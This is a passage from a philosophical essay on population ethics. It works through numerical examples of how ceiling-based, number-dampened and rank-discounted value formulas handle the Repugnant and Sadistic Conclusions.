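The same reward brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. Take 1,000 people spread evenly over 1,000 slightly different levels between 0.9 and 1. No two of them share a level, so every life counts in full, and together they are worth about 950. A, with its ten billion excellent lives, is worth less than 200, so the formula ranks the thousand barely good lives above it. In fact, 211 such lives would be enough. The total view, which the formula was meant to improve on, requires more than a trillion.

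With the gentler value of r, Z needs about 665 billion people at slightly different levels, which is still fewer than the number required on the total view. No choice of r prevents the result, because N people at N different levels are always worth the sum of their welfare. N can be as large as we like, since there is always another quality level between any two, and Kitcher likewise sets no limit on the number of classes into which a population might divide. So for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of barely good lives is better.

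The Repugnant Conclusion doesn't require everyone in Z to be at the same level, although philosophers usually draw Z that way. A difference of a ten-thousandth of a unit between one drab life and another hardly makes the conclusion easier to accept. In any real population, two people are unlikely to have exactly the same lifetime welfare. If no two people ever have, the formula would agree with the total view about every population that has ever existed, and the discount would apply only to simplified examples.

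A defender of the footnote could reply that "the same level" only meant roughly the same level. Parfit did deny that there are precise truths about how good most lives are. But rough equality doesn't sort lives into groups, so someone still has to decide which lives share a ceiling. As Parfit pointed out, two things can each be imprecisely equal to a third without being imprecisely equal to each other. A life at level 1 might be roughly as good as one at 0.95, and that one roughly as good as one at 0.9, and so on down the scale.

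### Bands of quality

The obvious fix is to use broad bands. Suppose that lives from 0 up to 10 share one ceiling, lives from 10 up to 20 share the next, and so on, with a life at exactly 10 belonging to the higher band. Within each band, the best life counts in full, the next at half, the next at a quarter, and so on. The thousand slightly different lives are now worth a little under 2. All lives below level 10 together can't be worth more than 20, so they can't outweigh A.

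Unfortunately, making someone slightly worse off can increase the total value if it moves them into a lower band. Two people at level 10 are together worth 15, but if one of them slips to 9.99, they are worth 19.99. A loss that the person might not even notice adds almost five points because the two no longer share a band.

The ranking of A against Z also depends on the width of the bands, though nothing about welfare determines how wide they should be. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal bands, the ceilings of those bands add up to m + 1. Barely good lives can therefore total up to 11 with ten bands, but up to 201 with 200 bands, which is enough for some Z to beat A. A more varied population of excellent lives would still beat that Z, since it could fill many bands too.

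Kitcher devised a way of handling arbitrary cut-offs in a view that needs a critical population size. Where several sizes are admissible, the degree to which one world is better than another is the share of those sizes on which it comes out better. We could treat the edges of bands the same way, keeping each band ten levels wide but letting the edges fall anywhere. If one of eleven people at level 10 falls to level 9, an edge separates that person from the others in one placement out of ten, so the harm is an improvement to degree 0.1. If the person falls to level 1 instead, an edge separates them from the others in nine placements out of ten, so the harm is an improvement to degree 0.9. Blurring the edges therefore makes the greater harm look better than the smaller one.

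Having only one boundary between levels causes fewer problems. While discussing critical levels, Parfit briefly suggested that there might be an upper limit on the combined value of lives below some level, but no limit for lives above it. Suppose the boundary is at 10. Everyone below it shares one ceiling, with the best lives counting first, and everyone at or above it counts in full. A is then worth a trillion, and all the lives below the boundary together can't be worth more than 20. The Pareto principle holds because nobody's welfare gets more weight when they become worse off. Mere Addition also holds.

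This seems to me the most defensible of the repairs, but it has two costs.

More than 100 billion people at level 10 would be better than A, which is the weaker Repugnant Conclusion again. Value also jumps at level 10. If a great many people live at 9.99, raising one of them to 10 adds about 10 points.

### Ceilings that overlap

Jumps disappear if nearby levels partly share a ceiling, sharing more of it the closer they are. One way to do this is to count lives from best to worst and discount each one by how much it overlaps with those already counted. Two lives overlap completely if they are at the same level, not at all if they are 100 levels apart, and proportionately in between. A life at level q whose overlaps add up to s then counts for q × rˢ. When everyone is at the same level, this gives the same values as before.

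With r at 1/2, the thousand slightly different lives are worth about 2, as they should be. Two people at level 10 are worth 15, and if one drops to 9 the total falls to about 14.5, so the original case of beneficial harm is gone. But the problem returns in a larger population. Suppose 101 people are at level 10. The last one counted has overlaps that add up to 100. If that person drops to level 9, each overlap shrinks from 1 to 0.99, and the sum falls to 99. The person's life then counts at twice the previous rate, while its quality has fallen by only a tenth, so the outcome improves. The improvement is minute, but the ranking is still wrong. Widening the overlap only increases the number of people needed to produce the failure. Removing it for every population size requires that overlap not shrink with distance at all, and then all levels share a single ceiling.

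The closest published proposal to this repair measures overlap by what lives are like. *The Saturation View*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, starts from the complaint that, on many rankings, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to create replicas of a few kinds of being. In a set of replies to comments on the proposal, also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill explains that the value of a life depends on its welfare and on how many relevantly similar lives already exist. Each near-duplicate adds less value than the last, and their total value tends towards a bound.

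MacAskill grants that valuing variety is not a new idea. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, a LessWrong post, compares ten equally happy people who are exactly alike with ten who are all different, and finds the second group more valuable. *Unique Entity Ethics Solves the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021) goes further and holds that any number of identical instances of a being, such as copies of an uploaded mind, matter exactly as much as one.

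Valuing variety gives a reason why another life should count for less, which Parfit's footnote does not. It also suggests that the discount should depend on how similar lives are rather than on whether they share a quality level. A monk and a footballer may have equally good lives with almost nothing in common, yet the per-level formula discounts one of them. Two drab lives that differ only by a single potato are at different levels, so the formula counts both in full. A discount for similarity would instead reduce the value of one of the drab lives and count the monk's and the footballer's almost in full.

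Whether this view blocks the Repugnant Conclusion depends on how varied barely good lives can be. Forethought holds that they can fill only a tiny part of the space of possible lives, so no population of them could match A's diversity. That is plausible for lives of muzak and potatoes, but less obvious for lives whose ecstasies only just make up for their agonies, since these might differ from one another as much as excellent lives do. The view also restricts the principles behind the paradox. It ranks a more equal population with a higher average as better only when that population is equally diverse, so it sometimes requires weighing people's welfare against the variety of their lives.

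### One ceiling for everyone

If the whole population shares one ceiling, nobody can escape the discount by moving to an emptier level. A ranking could do this by discounting each life according to its place among all lives. Ng's approach is to multiply average quality by the series that the per-level formula applies to each level:

V = average quality × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r),

where n is now the number of people in the whole population. With r at 1/2, two people at level 10 are worth 15, and one at 10 with one at 9 are worth 14.25, so the harm counts as a harm. The thousand slightly different lives are worth about 1.9, far below A's 200. Ng's three populations show where the cost has gone.

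| Ceilings | A | A+ | E | Principle violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each quality level | about 200 | about 202 | about 2.04 | Non-Antiegalitarianism |
| One for the whole population, multiplied by the average | about 200 | about 2.02 | about 2.04 | Mere Addition |

Adding people at level 1 doesn't reduce the value of the excellent lives if each level has its own ceiling. With a shared ceiling and an average, adding those 100 trillion worthwhile lives reduces A's value by about 99 per cent, even though they harm nobody in A.

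## What if each extra life adds less as the population grows?

Ng's series belongs to a family of rankings known as number-dampened, or variable-value, views. They multiply a population's average welfare by a function of its size:

V = average quality × f(n).

While the population is small, f rises almost in a straight line, so V is nearly proportional to total welfare. As the population grows, f flattens, and V comes to depend almost entirely on the average. The two extremes are the total view, where f(n) = n, and the average view, where f is constant.

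Two populations of the same size have the same f(n), so number-dampening ranks them by their total welfare. It therefore satisfies the Pareto principle and Non-Antiegalitarianism, unlike separate ceilings for each quality level. But it violates Mere Addition, so the main question is how bad those violations are.

### The last members of a species

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from the idea that an increase in population is worth more when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from its effects on existing people. Grill (2015) notes that the article opens with Leibniz, Kant and Aquinas, who all seem to have valued the preservation of animal species. In Sider's retelling of the argument, we go to great lengths to save the last members of an endangered species simply because so few are left, and perhaps something similar is true of people.

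Hurka presented his theory as a graph of value against population size, with a separate curve for each average quality of life. A world's value is the height of the curve for its average quality of life, measured at its population size. Along any one curve, each extra person adds less value than the one before.

The endangered species example supports this theory less than it seems to. We may want to save the species itself, and someone who holds the total view can add a separate value for a species' survival without discounting anybody's life. Wiśniewski (2015), in *Repugnancy, Marginalism, Transitivity, and Population Ethics*, reads Hurka as appealing to a duty to preserve humanity that becomes less stringent as our numbers grow, and notes that Hurka doesn't elaborate on it much. The example also concerns how many members are alive now, whereas in the theory as Sider states it, n counts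 everyone who ever lives. If f is flat by the time 100 billion people have lived, the last thousand survivors of a catastrophe would add almost nothing to f, although the example suggests we should value them most.

Wiśniewski looks for a better reason in the law of diminishing marginal utility. A first glass of water can save someone from dying of thirst, while the millionth is practically worthless to a person who has already drunk the others. But the ten-billionth life may be worth just as much to the person who lives it as the first life was to the first person.

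### The exponential form

Ng's Theory X′ uses the geometric series for f. Another way to write nearly the same function is

f(n) = 1 − exp(−n/s),

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The number s sets how soon the curve flattens. It reaches 63 per cent of its limit when the population equals s, 95 per cent at three times s, and 99.995 per cent at ten times s. If r equals exp(−1/s), Ng's series is just the exponential form multiplied by a constant, so the two rank all populations in the same way. Setting r to 1/2 corresponds to an s of about 1.44 people, and setting it one ten-billionth below 1 corresponds to an s of about 10 billion.

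The table compares A, with its 10 billion people at level 100, with populations at level 1.

| s | f(n) for A | Value of A | People at level 1 that Z must exceed to be better than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.99995 | just under 100 | no number is enough |
| 10 billion | 0.632 | 63.2 | no number is enough |
| 10 trillion | about 0.001 | about 0.1 | 1.05 trillion |

If s is 1 billion, A's value is close to its ceiling of 100, so Z can't outweigh it, because a population at level 1 can never be worth more than 1. If s is 10 trillion, A is far below its ceiling, and Z outweighs it with only slightly more than the trillion people that the total view requires. At level 0.01, Z still couldn't outweigh A, because its value could never exceed 0.01.

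Even then, about 100.5 billion people at level 100 are better than any population at level 1. The formula doesn't determine s, but for A itself to be better than every Z at level 1, s can't be more than about 995 billion.

The exponential form works because it has an upper limit. If the function grew more and more slowly but without limit, as the square root of n does, a large enough Z would still overtake A, as it did with the logarithm. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson stated this condition for number-dampening, and Bossert and colleagues later extended it to their wider class.

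### A critical level that moves

Adding a good life has two effects on V. It raises f, and, if the new person is below average, it also lowers the average. Suppose n people have a positive average a, and we add one person at level w. In a large population, the average falls by a fraction of about (1 − w/a)/n. If f grows by g per cent whenever the population grows by 1 per cent, the new person raises f by a fraction of about g/n. The world therefore gets better only if

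w > a × (1 − g).

The right-hand side is a critical level that changes with the size of the population. On the straight part of the curve, g is close to 1, so the critical level is close to zero, as on the total view. On the flat part, g is close to 0, so a new life must be about as good as the average to improve the outcome. For the exponential form, g equals x/(exp(x) − 1), where x is the population divided by s. The next table gives the critical levels when everyone already lives at level 100.

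| Population divided by s | Level a new life must exceed to add value |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 84.3 |
| 10 | 99.95 |

This solves the problem of Adam and Eve. With s at 10 billion, two people are so near the start of the curve that the critical level is almost zero, and creating a hundred children at level 99 makes the world much better. But if 100 billion people had already lived at level 100, creating those children would make the world worse.

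Larger groups have the same effect. Suppose that s is 10 billion and we add 10 billion people to A at level 40, which is far above the barely good level, without affecting anyone already in A. The average falls from 100 to 70, while f rises from 0.632 to 0.865, so the value drops from 63.2 to about 60.5.

Sider reports that Hurka knew his theory had consequences of this kind and thought them acceptable. Hurka's general defence is that, in a wide range of cases, his principles have more attractive consequences than either the average or the total view. Number-dampening does better than the average view in the Adam and Eve case, and better than the total view in the case of A and Z. If no ranking can satisfy every principle, it's reasonable to judge each ranking by its consequences across all cases.

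Ng similarly claimed that Theory X′ meets all of Parfit's requirements except Mere Addition, which it violates only "in less compelling cases". This is fair while the population is small compared with s, because only lives close to zero then fail to add value. It is much less convincing once f is flat, because even a life at level 99 can then make the world worse. Ng kept the total view for impartial comparisons, but allowed that when our own interests are affected, we may choose to trade them off against the good of future people.

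Changing the shape of f can't remove these violations. Number-dampening uses the average, so it has the limit property, meaning that adding enough people at one level makes the original group stop mattering. Bossert and colleagues prove that every ranking in their class that has this property and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion also violates Mere Addition.

To illustrate their argument with numbers, let s be 10 billion, so that A is better than every population at level 1, and add 100 trillion people at level 0.5 to A. The mixed population's average is about 0.51, so it is worse than an equally large population with everyone at level 1. Since A is better than that population, by transitivity A is also better than the mixed one. Yet the mixed population differs from A only in containing extra lives worth living.

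### Adding lives of torment instead

Number-dampening also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, even in small populations if s is small enough. Suppose that 1,000 people live at level 100 and s is 100, so that f is already flat. We must add either 1,000 people at level 1 or ten people at level −100.

| What we add to 1,000 people at level 100 | Average afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people at level 1 | 50.5 |
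| 10 people at level −100 | about 98 |

Since f is practically the same in both cases, the formula ranks adding the tormented people as better. This holds even if the alternative is to add only 21 people at level 1, which lowers the average to about 97.96, while adding the ten tormented people lowers it to 98.02. A barely good life is 99 units below the original average and a life of torment is 200 below, so about two barely good lives lower the average as much as one life of torment.

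With a larger s, the problem arises only in larger populations. If s is a million, f is nearly straight for populations of this size, and the formula, like the total view, ranks adding the 1,000 people at level 1 as better. But with 10 million people at level 100, f is flat again, and the formula ranks adding 10 million people at level 1 as worse than adding 100,000 people at level −100.

Arrhenius proved that Ng's geometric series leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, and Bossert and colleagues show that his proof works for every bounded f. They start with a group of good lives so large that f is near its limit and one tormented person would hardly change the average. They then compare adding that person with adding so many barely good lives that the average falls almost to their level. The increase in f is too small to make up for this fall, because f was already near its limit.

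Like the average view, number-dampening avoids the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, because f is always positive and V therefore has the same sign as the average. This is an advantage over subtracting a fixed critical level. The formula can rank adding tormented people above adding people whose lives are worth living only when the existing population is already doing well.

Bossert and colleagues also describe a ranking outside their class that has the limit property and avoids both conclusions. It ranks any world with just one person above any world with more, and every other comparison follows the total view. It also satisfies the Pareto principle. But it ranks one barely good life above ten billion excellent ones, so it is hardly a better solution.

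### The hermit and the ancient Egyptians

Hudson (1987) argued in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* that compromises between the total and average views share the faults of the average view. His hermit example is a problem for number-dampening as well as for the average view.

Suppose that s is 10 billion, that 20 billion other people ever live, and that the hermit would be at level 10. At that population, which is twice s, a new life adds value only if its level is above about 69 per cent of the average. If the ancient Egyptians and others flourished and the average is 50, the critical level is about 34, so creating the hermit makes the world worse. If they were wretched enough to bring the average down to 5, the critical level is about 3.4, so creating the hermit makes the world better.

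Hudson rejected the average view and all compromises, and defended the total view. In a passage Sider quotes, Hudson says that a compromise isn't attractive if it "has to bear the crushing weight of the objections" to the average view. Sider agrees that the argument refutes Hurka's theory. If adding a good life makes some world worse, we can imagine the same world except that ancient people were much more miserable, and adding that life will then make it better. But Sider says that not every compromise has this fault, since a ranking can give extra lives diminishing value and still satisfy Mere Addition.

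A defender of Hurka could accept part of Hudson's point. On number-dampening, the hermit's contribution depends on how many other people there are and how well they live. If the last members of a species are especially valuable, the number of other people should matter, and a hermit should add more to a nearly empty world. But this motive for Hurka's view is no reason to think that the hermit's contribution should fall because the Egyptians were happy. That dependence on others' happiness comes from multiplying f by the average.

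### Large background populations

The ancient Egyptians are part of the background population, which is everyone whose existence and welfare don't depend on what we choose. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) use this term in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. The background population can include past people and animals, and beings on distant planets. It doesn't affect which of our options is better on an additive view, which gives each life a value based on its quality and adds up these values. It can affect this on number-dampening and other non-additive views, but Tarsney and Thomas prove that many of these views agree with an additive view when the background population is large enough.

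Suppose the background contains N beings with an average of c, and we add a population X. The overall average then changes by

(total welfare of X − c × size of X)/(N + size of X).

The numerator is the value of X on critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of c. When N is very large, the denominator is almost the same for any two populations we might add, so comparing their effects on the average amounts to comparing their critical-level values. Number-dampening gives the same result, because f is flat once the background is large enough. If the critical-level view ranks X above Y, number-dampening ranks the background plus X above the background plus Y, as long as the background is large enough. How large it must be depends on X, Y and f.

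Egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality also converge on additive views as the background population grows, provided that the penalty changes smoothly with the distribution of welfare and the background keeps the same distribution. If the egalitarian view satisfies the Pareto principle and never counts a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person as bad, the additive view it converges on never gives less weight to benefits for the worse off than to benefits for the better off. Some forms of rank-discounting converge on the total view as the background grows, but only if their weights level off above zero and nobody we add is worse off than the worst-off being in the background.

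Real backgrounds may be very large. Tarsney and Thomas put the number of humans who have ever lived at about 100 billion. If 100 billion mammals have been alive at any given time since the dinosaurs died out, and a tenth of them are replaced each year, the total for mammals is about 6.6 × 10¹⁷. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10²⁰. Because most of these animals live short lives, their average lifetime welfare is probably close to zero, and it may well be negative.

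This brings the Repugnant Conclusion back in another form. Tarsney and Thomas define Repugnant Addition as the claim that, for any population of good lives and any lower positive level of welfare, there is some background population to which adding enough people at the lower level would be better than adding the good lives. Suppose the background is 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals with an average welfare of exactly zero, and s is 10 billion. Without the mammals, A is better than Z, however large Z is. With them, adding Z at level 1 is better than adding A once Z has about 1.5 million more people than the trillion that the total view requires. Budolfson and Spears found the same problem independently.

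Changing s can't solve this. The critical level for one more life always lies between zero and the average, so if the average is about zero, the critical level is too. A small s makes number-dampening behave like the average view with a critical level near zero, and a very large s makes it behave like the total view. If the background average is below zero, the result is even worse, because adding a large population whose lives are all slightly below zero can be better than adding a smaller population of good lives. A happier background would block Repugnant Addition at low levels by raising the critical level. But if an enormous civilisation elsewhere had an average of 50, our critical level would be about 50, which leads to the same Sadistic Conclusion as a fixed critical level of 50.

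Giving animals less weight doesn't entirely avoid the problem either. Tarsney and Thomas also try weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, using mice to represent all non-human mammals. This reduces the background population to the equivalent of about 23 trillion present-day humans. If its average welfare is zero, Z still needs less than 5 per cent more people than on the total view.

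The same convergence affects how much humanity's survival matters. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, we can either raise 10 billion present people from level 1 to level 1.5 or ensure that 10¹⁷ future people live at level 2. With no background population, survival is about twice as valuable as the improvement on the average view. With a background of 10¹³ beings at an average level of zero, it is about 4,000 times as valuable. With 10²⁰ such beings, it is about 40 million times as valuable, which is practically the same ratio as on critical-level utilitarianism.

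People who hold such views might also be open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy holds the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy holds the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with nearly neutral lives and send us proof. We would then have to act almost as if we held the total view. In the published version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) consider two ways of turning their results into arguments against non-additive views but endorse neither. Repugnant Addition is still a serious problem for anyone who adopted number-dampening to rank A above Z.

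One response is to ignore the background and count only people our choices could still affect. This would remove the ancient Egyptians from the hermit case. But an act could then be right because it improves our part of history, even though it makes the world as a whole worse.

It can also put people with the same values in conflict. Suppose Alice chooses first and Bruno later, and both want to maximise average welfare among people who live after their own choice. Alice must create either one person at level 0, who will die before Bruno chooses, or one person at level −1, who will live afterwards. Bruno must then create either three people at level 5 or one person at level 6.

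If Alice creates the person at level 0, Bruno will ignore that person and create the one at level 6, which gives an average of 3 for Alice. If she creates the person at level −1, Bruno will prefer to add three people at level 5, since this gives an average of 3.5, while adding the one at level 6 would give 2.5. Alice therefore creates the person at level −1. Both would have preferred the person at level 0 followed by the three at level 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for Alice and 5 for Bruno. Number-dampening has the same result if each person stands for a group large enough to make f flat.

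Even if we ignore the past, the background population may still be large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that perhaps 10¹³ wild mammals and 10¹⁶ wild vertebrates will live over the next century. Most of our choices will hardly change how many wild animals live at each level of welfare during that time.

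## What if the discount depends on a life's rank?

Number-dampening multiplies by the average quality of life, so the value a hermit's life adds depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. We can apply a single limit to the whole population without averaging if we rank lives by quality and multiply each life's quality by a weight that depends on its rank. If the weights shrink fast enough, their sum is finite, so the total value of lives of a given quality has a limit.

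Sider ranks lives from best to worst, so worse lives count for less. *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber 2014) starts with the worst life instead, which gives the most weight to the badly off. Population A is better than every population of barely good lives on both views, but they rank unequal populations differently.

### Starting with the best life

Sider calls his ranking geometrism. If the good lives in a population have levels w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, from best to worst, they are together worth

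V = w₁ + w₂/r + w₃/r² + … + wₙ/rⁿ⁻¹,

where r is greater than 1. With r at 2, each life counts for half as much as it would one place higher. Lives below zero form a separate line, which starts with the worst of them. Sider discounts them at the same rate and adds their negative sum to V.

If everyone is at level q, this is the series used for separate ceilings with 1/r in place of r, so the ceiling is q/(1 − 1/r). If r is 2, A is again better than any Z at level 1. Spreading people over slightly different levels no longer gets around the ceiling, because all lives are ranked together. The thousand lives between 0.9 and 1 that beat A when each level had its own ceiling are now together worth just under 2. The Pareto principle also holds, because making one person better off never lowers the quality of the life at any rank.

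Sider's main result is that adding a good life always makes a population better. Suppose r is 2, two people live at levels 10 and 4, and we add a third at level 6.

| Place in line | Weight | Level before | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | nobody | 4 |
| Value | | 12 | 14 |

The person at level 4 moves down a place and now contributes 1 instead of 2. But if we compare places instead of people, no place is held by someone worse off than before. In general, the newcomer takes the place of someone worse off, each person from there on moves down into the place of someone no better off, and the last person fills an empty place. Each place keeps its weight, so the sum must rise. The same argument shows that adding a life below zero always lowers the value.

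Geometrism therefore satisfies Mere Addition and avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. Sider uses it as a counterexample to Hudson, because creating one hermit with a good life is an improvement regardless of how many people lived in ancient Egypt or how good their lives were.

### Taking from the poor to give to the rich

Ng proved that a ranking that satisfies Mere Addition and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must violate Non-Antiegalitarianism. Geometrism violates it even in populations of two people. With r at 2, the second life counts for half, so levels 10 and 4 are worth 10 + 2 = 12, while two people at level 7.9 are worth 7.9 + 3.95 = 11.85. The equal population therefore counts as worse, even though its total is higher, at 15.8 against 14.

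If two people start at the same positive level, raising one by x and lowering the other by z changes the value by x − z/r, so the outcome is better whenever x exceeds z/r. With r at 2, taking 10 units of wellbeing from one person, destroying 4 of them and giving the remaining 6 to someone who was equally well off is an improvement. Arrhenius shows that the problem is general. Under rank discounting, every equal population of two or more people with good lives is worse than some unequal population of the same size with lower total wellbeing, which Arrhenius calls the Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.

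Sider thinks the most plausible versions have r close to 1. The effect is then small for two people but can still be large in a large population. Suppose that r is one ten-billionth above 1 and that 100 billion people live at level 100. The last place in the line then has about 1/22,000 of the weight of the first. If one person rises from 100 to 200 while 20,000 others fall from 100 to 1, the gain counts for 100 and the losses for only about 90, so the formula ranks the change as an improvement.

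Sider didn't endorse geometrism, and he named two problems with it in a footnote. One is that it has extreme results about distributive justice. The other arises in a variant of the hermit case with two hermits, where the Egyptians' welfare affects how much each hermit counts relative to the other.

Geometrism always gives the right answer about whether to create a hermit with a good life, but its answer about how to divide welfare between two hermits still depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Suppose r is 2 and the hermits could live either at levels 10 and 4 or both at level 8.1. If a great many Egyptians lived at level 2, the equal pair is better, by 13.15 to 13. If the Egyptians lived at level 6 instead, they rank between the two unequal hermits, so the worse-off hermit's weight shrinks to almost nothing and the unequal pair is better, by 16 to 15.15.

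### Starting with the worst life

Asheim and Zuber are economists with an interest in climate policy, which affects how many people will ever live. In its simplest form, their ranking gives a population with levels w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, now from worst to best, a value of

V = bw₁ + b²w₂ + … + bⁿwₙ,

where b is between 0 and 1. If everyone is at level q, the ceiling is qb/(1 − b). With b at 1/2 this is simply q, so A is worth just under 100 and Z at level 1 never reaches 1.

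This ranking favours equality. With b at 1/2, two people at levels 10 and 4 are worth 4/2 + 10/4 = 4.5, while two people at level 7.9 are worth about 5.9. But adding a person can make the world count as worse even when nobody is harmed. One person at level 10 is worth 5. If we add a second at level 1, the value falls to 1/2 + 10/4 = 3. The newcomer contributes 1/2, but the first person's weight drops from 1/2 to 1/4, which reduces their contribution by 2.5.

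In this small world, a newcomer must be above level 5 to make the world better. If b is one ten-billionth below 1, a newcomer to A must be above about level 63. Number-dampening with s at 10 billion requires only about level 42, so the new ranking violates Mere Addition more severely in A. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge the violation and note a common objection to the principle, that adding people with low positive welfare may increase inequality. Parfit's reply also applies here: the inequality is no reason to wish the worse-off had never lived.

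The full formula adds a critical level c, which may be zero or higher, and an increasing function g that transforms welfare:

V = b[g(w₁) − g(c)] + b²[g(w₂) − g(c)] + … + bⁿ[g(wₙ) − g(c)].

Asheim and Zuber call the resulting view rank-discounted critical-level generalized utilitarianism. It satisfies Non-Antiegalitarianism if, before the rank discount is applied, a gain to someone better off never counts for more than 1/b times as much as an equal gain to someone worse off. This means that g can't curve upwards too steeply. If g(w) = w, the condition holds for every b.

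### Seven axioms

Asheim and Zuber prove that a ranking has this form if and only if it satisfies seven axioms, three of which are standard. First, the ranking must be transitive and compare every pair of populations. Second, it mustn't jump when welfare changes slightly. Third, it must ignore people's identities, so that if we line up the people in two equally large populations from worst off to best off, and one population is at least as well off in every place and better off in some, that population is better.

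Two further axioms let us ignore people at the extremes. Adding the same person to two populations doesn't change which is better if that person is at least as badly off as everyone in both. If the populations are equally large, the same goes for a person at least as well off as everyone in both. These axioms make the weights geometric. A new worst-off person moves everyone else up one rank, and since this can't change which population is better, the weights at ranks 2, 3 and 4 must be in the same proportions as those at ranks 1, 2 and 3. Each weight is therefore the same multiple of the one before.

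According to the sixth axiom, there is a critical level c at which an extra person makes the population neither better nor worse, provided that nobody else is above c. If somebody is above c, adding a person at c makes the population worse, because it reduces the weight on the better-off person.

The total view and critical-level utilitarianism satisfy all six of these axioms but violate the seventh. It requires that whenever one population is better than another, there is some level such that arbitrarily large populations with everyone at that level rank between the two. The total view fails this when the two populations have totals of 5 and 10, because enough people at any positive level have a total above 10. The axiom forces b below 1, but it doesn't simply assume that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Asheim and Zuber mention a ranking that satisfies the axiom and still implies the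 Repugnant Conclusion. It uses the average when the number of people is odd and the total when it is even.

As b approaches 1, the weights become nearly equal and the ranking approaches critical-level generalized utilitarianism. As b approaches 0, the worst-off person's weight far exceeds everyone else's combined, and the ranking approaches leximin, which compares the worst-off people in two populations, then the second worst-off if the worst-off are equal, and so on. In the version of leximin that Asheim and Zuber consider, one person at level 100.1 is better than ten billion at level 100, because the single person is better off than the worst-off of the ten billion. They think this disqualifies leximin. With b at 1/2, even two people at level 100 are better than one at 100.1.

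### When good lives count as worse than terrible ones

The ceiling blocks the Repugnant Conclusion even if c is zero. If c is positive, it also blocks the weaker version for lives just above the critical level. If c is 10 and b is one ten-billionth below 1, the total value of lives at level 11 can't exceed 10 billion, while A is worth about 569 billion.

The Strong Sadistic Conclusion, later called the Very Sadistic Conclusion, is that for any population of terrible lives, some population of good lives is worse. Critical-level utilitarianism implies it whenever c is positive. Asheim and Zuber's ranking avoids it because the ceiling also limits the disvalue of lives between zero and c. With c at 10 and b at 1/2, no population at level 1 has a value below −9, and no population of good lives has a value below −10. A single person at level −100 has a value of −55, which is worse than any population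 of good lives.

The result is less reassuring when b is close to 1. With c at 10 and b one ten-billionth below 1, a population of 500 million people at level −100 has a value of about −54 billion, while the value of a population at level 1 approaches −90 billion as it grows. Enough good lives are therefore worse than 500 million lives of torment. The ranking avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion only because that conclusion requires every terrible population to be better than some population of good lives, and about 950 million people at level −100 would be worse than any population of good lives. Setting c at zero removes all such cases, because good lives then always have a positive sum. The ceiling already blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, so there is little reason to want a positive critical level.

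The ordinary Sadistic Conclusion, which concerns adding people to an existing population, remains even when c is zero. Pivato (2018), in *Rank-additive population axiology*, notes that rankings of this kind frequently lead to it. Suppose A exists and b is one ten-billionth below 1. Each newcomer at the bottom of the line reduces everyone else's weight, which lowers the value by about 63. Adding one person at level −100 therefore lowers the value by about 163, while adding three people at level 1 lowers it by about 187, so adding the tormented person counts as better.

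Asheim and Zuber prove a weaker guarantee if transformed welfare has an upper limit. For some negative level and some number of victims at that level, adding the victims is never better than adding any number of good lives, whatever population already exists. Number-dampening can't meet even this guarantee without also leading to the weaker Repugnant Conclusion. But the number of victims may be very large. An earlier version of their paper, *Escaping the Repugnant Conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber 2012), contains a condition from which we can calculate it. If c is zero, no life can be better than level 100 and the victims are at level −100, the guarantee begins at about 7 billion victims when b is one ten-billionth below 1, and at one victim when b is 1/2.

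### Two tyrannies

Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, give another argument for starting with the worst life, which applies even when the number of people is fixed. Suppose all generations would be equally well off, but the present one can make a sacrifice to give every later generation the same small benefit. On the total view, the sacrifice is worth making if there are enough later generations, however small the benefit. The same is true of prioritarian views, which add up people's welfare after transforming it so that gains to the worse off count for more. On leximin, the sacrifice is never worth making, because it would leave the present generation worst off.

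The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden named these results the tyranny of aggregation and the tyranny of non-aggregation. Avoiding each one places only a very modest requirement on a ranking. To avoid the tyranny of non-aggregation, it must sometimes allow a small enough loss to one person for the sake of large gains to everyone else. To avoid the tyranny of aggregation, it must allow some tiny loss to the best off, however many there are, for the sake of a large enough gain to a badly off person.

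Asheim and Zuber show that a ranking which weights people by rank can't meet both requirements if it also satisfies replication invariance, the principle that two equally good distributions remain equally good when we add the same number of copies of everyone in each. Replication invariance makes a person's weight depend on relative rank, such as being in the bottom tenth. As the population grows, each person near the bottom becomes a smaller share of it and loses weight, while the top half as a group keeps the same weight. Tiny losses to enough people at the top therefore outweigh a large gain to someone near the bottom. The only exception is a ranking that gives all the weight to the worst-off person, which is the tyranny of non-aggregation.

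Absolute rank avoids this. The third worst-off person has the same weight among ten people as among ten billion. With b at 1/2, that weight is 1/8, and everyone better off has a combined weight of less than 1/8, no matter how many there are. A gain of one unit to this person therefore justifies a loss of one unit to everyone better off. Other weights would also work. For example, they could fall linearly to zero after a certain number of people, though anyone beyond that number would then count for nothing. Asheim and Zuber find that weights based on absolute rank meet both requirements only if someone besides the worst-off person counts and each weight is at least some fixed fraction of the sum of all later weights.

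But that fraction can be tiny. If b is one ten-billionth below 1, the people above someone can together have about 10 billion times that person's weight. The tyranny of aggregation therefore remains in practice, because the badly off person's gain is sure to outweigh the others' losses, however many people lose, only if each loss is less than a ten-billionth of that gain.

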